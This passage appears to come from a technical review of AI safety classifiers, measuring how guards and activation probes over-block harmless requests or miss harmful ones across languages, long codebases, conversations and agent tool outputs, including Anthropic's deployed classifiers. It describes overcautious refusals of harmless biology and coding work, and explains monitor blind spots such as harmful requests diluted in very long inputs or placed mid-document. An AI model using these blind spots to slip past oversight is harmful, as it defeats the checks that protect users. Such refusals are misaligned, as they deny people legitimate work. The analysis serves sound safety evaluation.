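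Cases from the same template provide less evidence than independent cases, because a guard that fails on one will often fail on the others. The implicit-hate cases in each language came from about 20 templates, which made the gap expected by chance 1.7 times as large as for independent cases. That gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so about 140 of these cases provide as much evidence as about 48 independent ones.

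Even so, some of the differences are far too large to be due to chance. The larger Qwen3Guard's miss rates differed by 68.6 points between English and Hindi, compared with 23.5 points expected by chance. Excluding Hindi, the largest gap was 54.9 points, between English and Arabic, compared with about 20.1 expected by chance.

Sabadin and colleagues also report, as a main finding, that PolyGuard flags the most harmless statements in Arabic and misses more hate there than in any other language except Hindi. The higher miss rate is well supported, but the evidence on false positives is weaker. PolyGuard's false-positive rates differed by only 12.3 points across all the languages, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6, so its 69.0% in Arabic may be the highest rate only by luck.

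### Does IndicGuard have a stable threshold?

In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model for ten South Asian languages and English. It is based on Gemma 3, a small model from Google, and labels both user requests and model responses as safe or unsafe. The data include local topics such as caste and religion, but the researchers produced most of the language versions with Google Translate, so native speakers did not write the test cases in all ten languages.

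Bramhecha and colleagues claim that the guard "maintains a calibrated threshold" because its average F1 was 0.8800 on requests and 0.8846 on responses. These similar averages don't support the claim, because F1 combines false positives and misses, and very different mixtures of the two can produce nearly the same score. Suppose a guard is tested in three languages, with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases in each. The F1 below is calculated like their main measure, as the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe labels, weighted by the number of cases.

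| | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 12% | 12% | 0.880 |
| Second language | 20% | 4% | 0.879 |
| Third language | 4% | 20% | 0.879 |

The second and third languages have the same F1, but the false-positive rate is five times as high in the second. IndicGuard's F1 on requests ranged from 0.872 in Tamil to 0.891 in English, and its false-positive rates could still differ this much between languages.

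The two averages are also close partly because they combine different kinds of content. On culturally specific cases, average F1 was 0.852 for requests and 0.825 for responses, a difference almost six times the 0.0046 that the researchers cite. In Telugu, the scores on those cases were 0.846 and 0.805.

Bramhecha and colleagues also report that IndicGuard wrongly flagged 0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which includes unsafe prompts for contrast. Their other figures cast doubt on this result, because they report flag rates of 58.44% for all prompts and 58.57% for the unsafe ones. With no safe prompts flagged, these two rates can be this close only if nearly every prompt was counted as unsafe. The figures fit 263 flags among 450 prompts, with 449 counted as unsafe and one as safe.

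XSTest has 450 prompts, of which 250 are safe and 200 are unsafe. If the researchers used the standard set and mislabelled most of the safe prompts, at least 63 of the 263 flagged prompts must have been safe, so the true false-positive rate would be at least 25%.

IndicGuard may still be useful. It outscored CultureGuard, the multilingual guard its design builds on, in nearly every comparison. To show that its threshold is stable, the researchers would need to report false-positive and miss rates for each language, on harmless cases with reliable labels.

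### Local subjects in African languages

Native speakers can improve translated tests by checking them, which takes less work than writing every case. Azime and colleagues used a language model to write harmless and harmful prompts about the same local situation, then had native speakers label them and correct the translations. A guard can't use the general topic to separate the prompts in one Swahili pair, because both concern charities in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The harmless prompt asks how to register a charity, and the harmful one asks for a fraudulent email from a refugee agency.

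Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts in the African languages, while the other guards tended to flag harmless ones. Lowering every guard's threshold would therefore help the first two but make the others worse. The commercial general-purpose models made both errors much less often.

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested whether guard models could apply locally relevant rules. They began with English questions from a project involving 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders. They used language models to turn each question into a policy and two conversations, one that followed the policy and one that broke it, and then used Google Translate to produce versions in ten African languages. Native speakers of four of these languages checked small samples, and the researchers used the results to set a minimum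 quality score for all translations.

The table gives F1 out of 100 for seven guards.

| Guard | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
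| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| NeMoGuard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Some low scores reflect the task as well as the language. In one example, the policy forbids the assistant from presenting a pastor's work in Nigeria as a path to quick wealth, and the assistant breaks it by calling a new ministry potentially lucrative. In any language, that violation hardly fits the fixed safety categories of guards such as Qwen3Guard and NeMoGuard. DynaGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard are designed to apply whatever policy the operator supplies.

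Abdullahi and colleagues don't report false-positive rates, and F1 is a poor substitute here. If half of the conversations break their policy, a guard that flags every conversation gets an F1 of about 67, so CultureGuard's 67.0 in the African languages is no better than flagging everything. PolyGuard scores slightly lower in every setting, and NeMoGuard's 1.4 means it missed nearly all the violations.

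Abdullahi and colleagues report that CultureGuard missed more violations in English than in either of the other settings. Since its misses fell while its F1 dropped by almost 20 points, its false positives must have risen. With equal numbers of compliant and non-compliant conversations, the published scores imply that it wrongly flagged at least half of the compliant ones when both texts were in an African language. A higher threshold might reduce those false positives, but F1 alone can't show how many violations the guard would then miss.

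Translating the policy cut the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's F1 from 81.5 to 52.0 on conversations that were already in African languages. The smaller version lost 6.6 points, while DynaGuard and Qwen3Guard gained 7.6 and 11.5 points. An operator who can write the policy in either language should test their guard with both versions of the policy before choosing one.

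## Long inputs, code and multi-turn conversations

Programmers paste whole codebases into chatbots, and AI agents read dozens of emails or web pages in one task. Developers usually set detector thresholds on much shorter messages. Extra length can raise or lower a detector's scores, depending on how it combines information from different parts of the text.

### From thousands of token scores to one

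A probe scores every token, but the threshold applies to a single number. The simplest probe averages the token scores v₁ to vₙ:

score = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Suppose harmless tokens score 0 and each token of a 50-token harmful request scores 10. In a 500-token prompt, the average score is 1. In a 900,000-token input, the same request makes up 0.006% of the text and the average is 0.0006, so a threshold that catches the short prompt will miss the long one.

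An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. Token j gets the weight

wⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ))

where aⱼ is a learned measure of its importance. If a is 5 higher for the harmful tokens than for the rest, each of them counts 148 times as much as a harmless token. The 50 tokens then carry 89% of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but less than 1% in a 900,000-token input.

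Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, but it gives harmless text more chances to cross the threshold. If 1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts cross it, a harmless input 900 times as long would cross it 99.99% of the time (1 − 0.99⁹⁰⁰) if its parts were independent. The true rate should be lower for a codebase, because the same names and style recur throughout and its parts are therefore not independent.

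In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured a similar effect in guards. They cut harmless texts into 64-word pieces and counted a text as flagged if the guard flagged any piece. The false-positive rate, averaged over six guards, rose from 21.8% with four pieces to 44.3% with 64 and 75.5% with 512. If pieces were flagged independently, the rate at four pieces would imply 98% at 64. That comparison is rough because each text contained one harmless test sample among neutral filler, and the sample probably caused many of the flags in the shortest texts.

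### Probes on inputs of 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues tested these ways of combining scores on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, none of them long. For each design they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on validation data:

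weighted error = (sum of each error rate × its weight) / (sum of the weights)

The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. The threshold came from the same calculation, but the validation data contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the threshold minimised (50 × false-positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55. The weight of 2 affected only the final test score.

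The researchers made long harmless inputs by padding short coding requests from their test set with related GitHub repositories, to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. They padded a separate set of attacks similarly, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The table compares some of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a guard. A head is one set of learned weights, and a probe with several heads adds up their results.

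| Detector | Short coding requests flagged | Long harmless inputs flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Highest point of a moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Highest token per head, trained as an attention probe | 1.88% | 43.97% | 0.0% |
| Highest token per head, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
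| Rolling windows (the selected probe) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs as well | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a guard | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% |

The averaging probe caught about two of 231 long attacks, yet its false-positive rate was lower on long inputs than on short ones, so an operator who watched only the flag rate would see nothing wrong. The 20-head probe had the opposite problem, flagging about 1% of the short coding requests but 82% after the researchers padded them with code. Users would notice this quickly. One unconfirmed complaint, *[Bug Report] Immediate "Content Not Permitted" Error on 300k Token Codebase Input*, describes Google AI Studio rejecting a harmless codebase within three seconds.

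The selected probe combines an average with a maximum. It slides a window of ten tokens along the input and calculates an attention-weighted average inside each window:

window score = (sum of wⱼvⱼ over ten tokens) / (sum of wⱼ over the same ten)

The probe's score is its highest window score. Each window holds only ten tokens, so 900,000 tokens of surrounding code can't dilute a harmful sentence. A single odd token also has less influence than it would in a maximum over individual tokens, because it usually shares its window with nine ordinary ones.

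Training an attention probe on long inputs worked about as well but took 22 times the computing resources. The activations for inputs of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the memory of the chips used for training, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. They also improved on the selected probe by passing its uncertain cases, less than 10% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cascade similar to Anthropic's. The margins of error are too wide to rank the best methods with confidence.

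### Would a different threshold have been enough?

Kramár and colleagues don't report AUROC on long inputs, but they give results with misses weighted 1 instead of 5, which favours higher thresholds. With that weight, the highest-token design trained as an attention probe flagged 3.82% of long harmless inputs instead of 43.97%, and missed 2.16% of long attacks. This probe can therefore separate most long attacks from harmless code, and its original threshold was too low for long inputs.

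The same change raised its miss rate on short attacks from 8.35% to 24.13%. Raising the threshold only for long inputs would avoid this increase, but Kramár and colleagues didn't test that. The change in weights may also have led them to select a different one of the 100 trained versions, so the two sets of results may come from different probes.

The averaging probe flagged 0.5% of long harmless inputs and 0.87% of long attacks, so at its threshold it could hardly tell them apart. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, these rates would imply an AUROC of about 0.56, although that estimate is based on only six flagged inputs.

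### Guards on long documents

Guards that read text have similar trouble with long documents. Chen and colleagues tested 15 open guards, counting strict and lenient settings separately, on short harmful or harmless samples hidden in Wikipedia text. Average recall on harmful samples fell from 76% in 256-word texts to 25% in 32,768-word texts. Results varied across the guards, as five of them show.

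| Guard | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words | False-positive rate, 256 words | False-positive rate, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 87.9% | 33.5% | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% |

WildGuard's false-positive rate on long texts is high partly because the researchers counted unreadable verdicts as errors, and 40% of its verdicts on these texts were unreadable.

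Chen and colleagues also filled whole texts with copies of the same harmful sample to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. Recall then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the original loss came from dilution. Internal measurements of six of the guards support this, showing that added harmless text reduced attention to the harmful passage and narrowed or reversed the gap between the scores for "unsafe" and "safe".

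For Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, recall and false positives fell together, which suggests that a lower threshold would help with long texts, though probably not enough. Under the bell-curve approximation, Llama Guard 3's AUROC fell from about 0.90 to 0.77. Lowering its threshold until it again flagged 7.9% of harmless texts would raise its recall on the longest texts from 14.5% to about 36%, still far below its 66% on short ones.

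Recall also depends on where the harmful passage is. In requests of 16,384 words, average recall was 31 points higher when the passage was at the start or end than when it was in between. Kramár and colleagues put many of their attacks at the start or end, so their tests may understate how often some detectors miss harmful passages.

Checking a document piece by piece restores much of the recall. With piece sizes chosen for each guard and text length, six guards' average F1 rose from 64.9 to 82.0 out of 100, but their false-positive rate also rose, from 16.9% to 29.4%. Larger pieces cause fewer false positives. In the longest texts, the rate was 34.9% with 512-word pieces, less than half the rate with 64-word pieces. Developers with access to a guard's weights can instead sharpen the parts of its attention that identify harmful passages, which gave an F1 of 76.4 with 21.9% false positives.

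Detectors can become worse at ranking harmful inputs above harmless ones as inputs get longer, even when harmful content runs through the whole text. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) studied a guard that compares the activations at the end of a prompt with those of 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples, all of them short. Averaged over two underlying models, the guard's AUROC for harmful content fell from 0.74 on inputs of up to 256 tokens to 0.55 on inputs of more than 1,000.

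Dilution doesn't explain much of that drop. A simple text comparison that read only the first 256 tokens of the same long prompts reached AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.81, so the harmful topic was clear from the start. The more likely cause is that long prompts have different activations from short ones, whatever their subject. When Ronchetti added a set of longer examples for the guard to use on longer inputs, the AUROC rose to 0.72. Taking readings every 256 tokens and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 0.83. A new threshold could not have done this, because the original guard ranked long prompts little better than chance.

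### The effect of code itself

A long codebase differs from a short chat message in content as well as length. Kramár and colleagues' short prompts help to separate the two, because the ordinary test prompts were all coding requests, while the ordinary validation prompts included none. The probes wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 1.9% of these short coding requests, but one of them flagged 82% after padding, so code alone can't explain the failure on long inputs.

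The false positive rates still matter in a busy coding service, where they would mean 1,000 to 19,000 false flags per million harmless requests. The paper gives no matching rates for the non-coding validation prompts, so we can't tell whether code raised them somewhat.

Harmful text doesn't seem harder to detect in code than in other filler. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia text with source code, six guards' average recall fell from 84% in the shortest texts to 49% in the longest. With real chatbot conversations as filler, it fell from 69% to 27%. Harmful sentences may stand out more against code.

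Some detectors fail on code regardless of its length. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained classifiers to detect prompt injections and tested them on subjects outside the training data. A classifier built on the small language model DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of attacks in code but nearly all attacks in the other subjects. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies wrongly flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts, though its recall on legal texts was unaffected.

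Formatting can trigger false positives too. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran 15 prompt-injection detectors on harmless text, including README files, which describe software projects. PIGuard, an open detector, flagged 24.6% of the README excerpts, but only 5.6% after Liu removed the markup. Many of the flagged excerpts were full of tables, badges and links and contained no instructions.

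Coding assistants can also refuse harmless work without any guard. *SkillShield* (2026) adds written security rules to a coding agent's instructions and tests them on 731 harmless software tasks with six language models. Under five existing defences, none of the models refused a task on safety grounds. Most versions of the new rules caused refusals in less than 1% of tasks, but one version, which derived broad principles from past failures, made a Qwen3 model refuse 16.3%.

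### Harmless questions about security

The subject of a short prompt can matter more than whether it contains code. Kramár and colleagues' security experts collected harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers exploited a known flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. Each probe flagged between 4.7% and 17.5% of these questions. The selected probe flagged 6.7%, almost ten times its rate on ordinary coding requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a guard, flagged 14.1%.

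This gap is partly deliberate. The researchers considered occasional false positives on such questions acceptable, and the weight of 2 reflects that. But these false positives mostly affect people who ask about security every day, such as defenders and students. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 149 questions, so each one accounts for 0.7 percentage points.

Shire and Kim found a larger problem in prompt-injection detectors, where one classifier with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. They trained three kinds of classifier five times each and tried every threshold. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of these prompts. The closest kind of classifier still flagged about 23% of them on average.

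When Shire and Kim retrained with added harmless security-related examples, false positives nearly disappeared on test prompts they had written in a similar style, but the false positive rate stayed far above 10% on prompts from public collections. Developers who write both the extra training examples and the test prompts can therefore overestimate how well they have solved the problem. Shire and Kim didn't test whether training on prompts from public collections would have worked better.

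### Conversations

A conversation can become harmful gradually, so a detector has to check earlier messages as well as the latest one. Kramár and colleagues used artificial conversations about security, of which some escalated from an innocent start to a clear attack and others stayed harmless. The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks.

| Detector | Harmless conversations flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
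|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 8.20% | 63.32% |
| Attention | 3.28% | 35.91% |
| Early design found by automated search | 1.64% | 33.20% |
| Rolling windows (the selected probe) | 11.48% | 26.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a guard | 19.67% | 13.51% |
| Highest point of a moving average | 75.41% | 5.41% |
| Highest token per head, trained as an attention probe | 70.49% | 2.70% |

The two probes that missed the fewest attacks also flagged most of the harmless conversations. A higher threshold would reduce those false positives but let more attacks through. A security conversation contains many phrases that look like part of an attack, and one high-scoring phrase is enough to trigger these probes. Length isn't the main cause of the false positives, since the moving-average probe flagged only 13.55% of harmless inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

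The rates are consistent with a test set of only about 61 harmless conversations, so the lowest rate, 1.64%, would be one flagged conversation. The gap between 2% and 75% is too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the better probes could be due to chance.

### Agents and repeated checks

An agent gives its detectors even more chances to make a mistake, because they may check every email, web page or database record that it reads. If a detector has a false-positive rate of p at each check and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

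1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if each check has a 5% chance of raising an alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is 23% over five checks, 40% over ten and 64% over 20. If the checks are not independent, the chance over n checks, each with alarm rate p, can be anywhere from p to n × p, up to a maximum of 100%.

Liu measured how often false alarms would stop an agent's work. Liu collected harmless tool outputs (the text that an agent's tools return) by replaying the correct steps for tasks in two simulated environments, AgentDojo (office work, banking and travel) and τ-bench (customer service). A task counted as stopped if the detector flagged any of its tool outputs. The last column uses a separate threshold that flags 1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs.

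| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% | 72.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.4% |
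| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 82.2% |

AgentDojo tasks had about 3.5 outputs on average. With ProtectAI v2's flag rate of 30.1% per output, the formula predicts that 71% of tasks would stop, close to the actual 69%. The same detector flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages, so a test on prose would not have revealed the high flag rate on AgentDojo.

Many of these false alarms have little to do with the text's content. PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a message confirming a password update. On a larger set, removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in recall. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless outputs, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of attacks. Removing the field names corrected a shift in its scores but did not enable it to recognise these attacks.

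Horizon-Labs, by contrast, trained its detector on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, and that detector did best in both environments. Where an attack appears seems to matter more than its wording. PIGuard's training data included most of the attacks used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, it caught 52% of the attacks it had been trained on and 56% of the rest.

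Gao tried to allow for repeated checks when setting the threshold. The probes predicted whether an agent would obey a planted instruction in AgentDojo from its activations just after it received the instruction. Gao grouped ten attempts at each task and set the threshold using the highest score in each group among attempts in which the agent did not obey, so a group with any false alarms counted as one false alarm. Thresholds intended to give false alarms in at most 10% of groups gave them in 18.7 to 20.0% of new groups. If the old and new tasks had come from the same population, an excess that large would occur about 0.2% of the time, so the tasks probably differed in ways that affected the scores.

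One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts. At the threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, it flagged none of the 38 groups in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction at least once.

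## What operators of deployed classifiers report about wrongly blocked requests

Researchers who test a detector know which of their prompts are harmful, but a company that runs one on live traffic has far more data and few labels, because nobody reads most users' conversations. Most of the production figures Anthropic has published for its classifiers are therefore flag rates, which count correct and wrong flags together.

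### What a flag rate can show

If an operator reads a sample of the flagged exchanges, it can estimate how much harmless traffic the classifier flags:

wrongly flagged share of traffic = flag rate × share of flags that are wrong

At a flag rate of 0.05%, a classifier wrongly blocks 0.045% of all requests if nine in ten flags are wrong, and 0.025% if half are. Even without reviewing any flagged requests, an operator knows that this share can't exceed 0.05%. A low flag rate is therefore good evidence that the classifier wrongly blocks few requests overall, but it doesn't show how many harmful requests the classifier misses.

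Operators can measure the flag rate before launch with a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores live traffic but blocks nothing. The rate may change after launch because some blocked users reword the question and try again, which can produce several flags for one request, while others stop asking about the subject.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first generation of Anthropic's guards. One guard reads the user's request and another reads Claude's reply as Claude writes it. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, because the researchers had prioritized resistance to attacks. An improved version refused about 1.74%. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, a third version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal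 rate by 0.38 percentage points compared with Claude alone.

Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds for the chemical-weapons version by trying many combinations for the two guards and keeping the one that caught the most attacks within three limits. The guards could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations and at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The false-positive rate on single-turn WildChat prompts could be at most 5%.

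An increase of 0.38 points in 5,000 conversations is only 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's announcement of the paper calls the increase not statistically significant, which would be right for two unrelated samples of 5,000 if Claude alone refused at least about 0.8% of conversations. But a guard placed around a model can only add refusals. If the researchers compared the same conversations and replies with and without the guards, all 19 came from the guards, and the only uncertainty is how common such refusals are in the rest of the traffic. The 95% confidence interval would then be about 0.23 to 0.59 points, so the result isn't evidence that the guards added no refusals.

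### Why the 2026 paper gives 0.38% as a refusal rate

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate of their final system with "a refusal rate of 0.38%" for the earlier one. The 0.38% is the share of conversations that the guards added to Claude's own refusals, so it leaves out any that the guards flagged but Claude would have refused anyway. The 0.05% counts every query that the new system flagged, so on this point the comparison slightly favours the older system.

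The older figure is a share of conversations and the newer one is a share of queries, which makes the newer figure look better. If conversations averaged five queries and the guards flagged one query in each conversation they stopped, the older figure of 0.38% of conversations would be about 0.08% of queries.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the 2026 paper, calls the change from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop and describes the newer figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The paper doesn't support that description, because its figure counts all refused queries, harmful or not. The paper also contains a better comparison, with a version of the older two-guard design that Cunningham and colleagues built to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reported its refusals as a share of queries too.

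| System | Production queries refused | Computing cost relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate guards for request and reply | 0.073% | 100% |
| One guard that reads the request and reply together | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade of guards | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system: a probe, then the probe and a guard combined | 0.050% | 3.5% |

By this measure, the final system refuses about a third less often than the older design, but more often than either of the systems in between. It costs less than those two and resists attacks better.

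Some of the differences may come from the traffic. The older design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final system was tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper is inconsistent about when the 0.050% was measured. According to the main text, it comes from a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, but according to an appendix, all four rates come from the first week after deployment.

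### From WildChat to live traffic

The first two systems in the table are the clearest test of whether a threshold set on public chats works on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production queries. Karne's thresholds, by contrast, flagged two to almost four times the intended share of a second public collection.

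If scores on harmless queries followed a bell curve and nearly all the flags were false positives, a drop of about 0.1 standard deviations would explain the first rate, and a drop of 0.3 would explain the second. Both shifts are small, but at such a strict target the larger one cuts the flag rate by more than half. The same WildChat target also produced live rates that differ by a factor of almost two. A developer who sets a threshold this way can roughly predict the live flag rate, but should measure the exact figure in a shadow deployment.

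The rates may be lower because live traffic contains fewer questions about chemistry and biology than WildChat, fewer real attempts to get help with weapons, or more routine work that scores very low. They don't show whether the guards missed more attacks. If harmful requests also scored lower in live traffic, the WildChat threshold was too high for them. Lowering it until the guard flagged 0.1% of live queries would catch more of these attacks without exceeding the flag rate the developers originally accepted.

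### Why a cascade can tolerate first-stage errors

In the final system, a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a guard. The system then combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × guard score

The system refuses the exchange only if this final score is too high. Since it refuses 0.05% of all queries, about one in 110 escalated exchanges ends in a refusal. The other 109 continue as normal, so most of the probe's false positives use extra computing time but don't affect users.

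If running the second-stage guard on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the earlier cascade took about 0.43 units. Its first stage, a smaller guard, took about 0.33, and running the second stage on the roughly 10% of traffic passed on to it took another 0.10. The final system uses a probe that takes almost no compute, so its total is about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's. If a change in traffic doubled the share that the probe escalates, the system would still use only about a quarter as much compute as the earlier cascade.

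Misses at the first stage are more serious, because the guard checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates. If harmful requests in some language score too low on the probe, the system will miss them however good the guard is.

The second stage may also fail to correct some of the probe's false positives, because the probe's score still carries 55% of the weight. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than their external guards did, although they had set all of them to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but they don't say how many more. Detectors with the same average flag rate can therefore flag scientists' benign requests at different rates.

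Cunningham and colleagues also describe a two-stage system at OpenAI, whose first stage checks only whether the content is about biology. Such a system would regularly send a biologist's harmless questions to the second stage, but the biologist would notice only if the second stage wrongly blocked one.

### How an average hides a slice

An overall false-positive rate of 0.05% can include a far higher rate in one part of the traffic. Suppose a language makes up 0.5% of traffic and the guard has a false-positive rate of 5% in it. That language adds 0.5% × 5%, or 0.025 percentage points, half of the overall rate. Its speakers would be about 200 times as likely as other users to have a harmless request blocked.

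The flag rate in a slice of traffic can't exceed the overall flag rate divided by the slice's share of traffic. For an overall rate of 0.05%, the limits are as follows.

| Slice's share of traffic | Highest possible flag rate in the slice |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.05% | 100% |

The average therefore rules out a serious false-positive problem in a widely used language, but the guard could still block every request in a rare one. Anthropic's training data includes prompts translated between languages, which may reduce the risk. Cunningham and colleagues do not break down their production rates by language, profession or subject, so outsiders can't check whether any group is blocked more often.

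Sharma and colleagues found such a gap when they tested the chemical-weapons guards on two sets of harmless exam questions. The false-positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 26.05% on graduate-level ones from GPQA. Among guards equally resistant to attacks, the larger ones generally had fewer false positives on these questions. Part of the problem was therefore poor ranking, which a new threshold would not have fixed.

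Sharma and colleagues also tested the guards on 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat. Claude refused 3.6% of them, and the guards blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the share they added on general traffic. Some of those blocks may have been correct, because the filter that chose the queries checked only whether they were about chemistry.

In a more extreme example, Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models when it released the model in June 2026. Willison (2026), a blogger who covers AI, quotes the company's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the limits would affect 30% of their traffic. If they sent 1% of all traffic, the figure would be 3%.

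Anthropic meant to restrict this work, so many of these cases would not be errors. It had also planned to hide the limits from users, which would have prevented them from reporting mistakes. After criticism, the company made the limits visible and apologised, and it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### Claude Fable 5 and the 5% of sessions

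Fable 5's other classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When one of them flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions, and acknowledged that it had deliberately made the classifiers cautious. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that the figure includes correct flags, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions disrupted by mistake.

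The figure is a hundred times the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, but it is measured per session rather than per query, and a session can contain many queries. If each query independently had a 0.05% chance of being flagged, a session of 100 queries would have a 4.9% chance of at least one flag. Fable 5's classifiers also covered far more subjects, including most requests about biology and chemistry.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test from June 2026, gives a rough idea of how much wrongful blocking varied by subject. The test sent Fable 5 the first 15 MMLU questions in each of eight subjects.

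| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so Fable 5's classifiers probably caused the blocks. The overall rate of 36% means little, because it depends on which subjects the author chose. The samples are also small, so the true rate in high-school biology could be as low as 78%, and the rate in the last three subjects combined could be as high as 8%.

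The fallbacks also affected independent evaluations of the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's fallback rate varied between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench. An outside tester could therefore attribute Opus 4.8's results to Fable 5.

### Intended blocks of harmless requests

Most of the blocks on biology questions were intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to flag some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The same post announced a new cybersecurity classifier, which blocked a reported way around the safeguards in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but Anthropic did not say by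 how much.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic loosened these safeguards in August. The company rewrote the rules that define permitted and restricted content, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model fell by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to that model. Because Anthropic retrained the classifier and changed what it was supposed to block, we can't tell how much a higher threshold alone would have reduced fallbacks.

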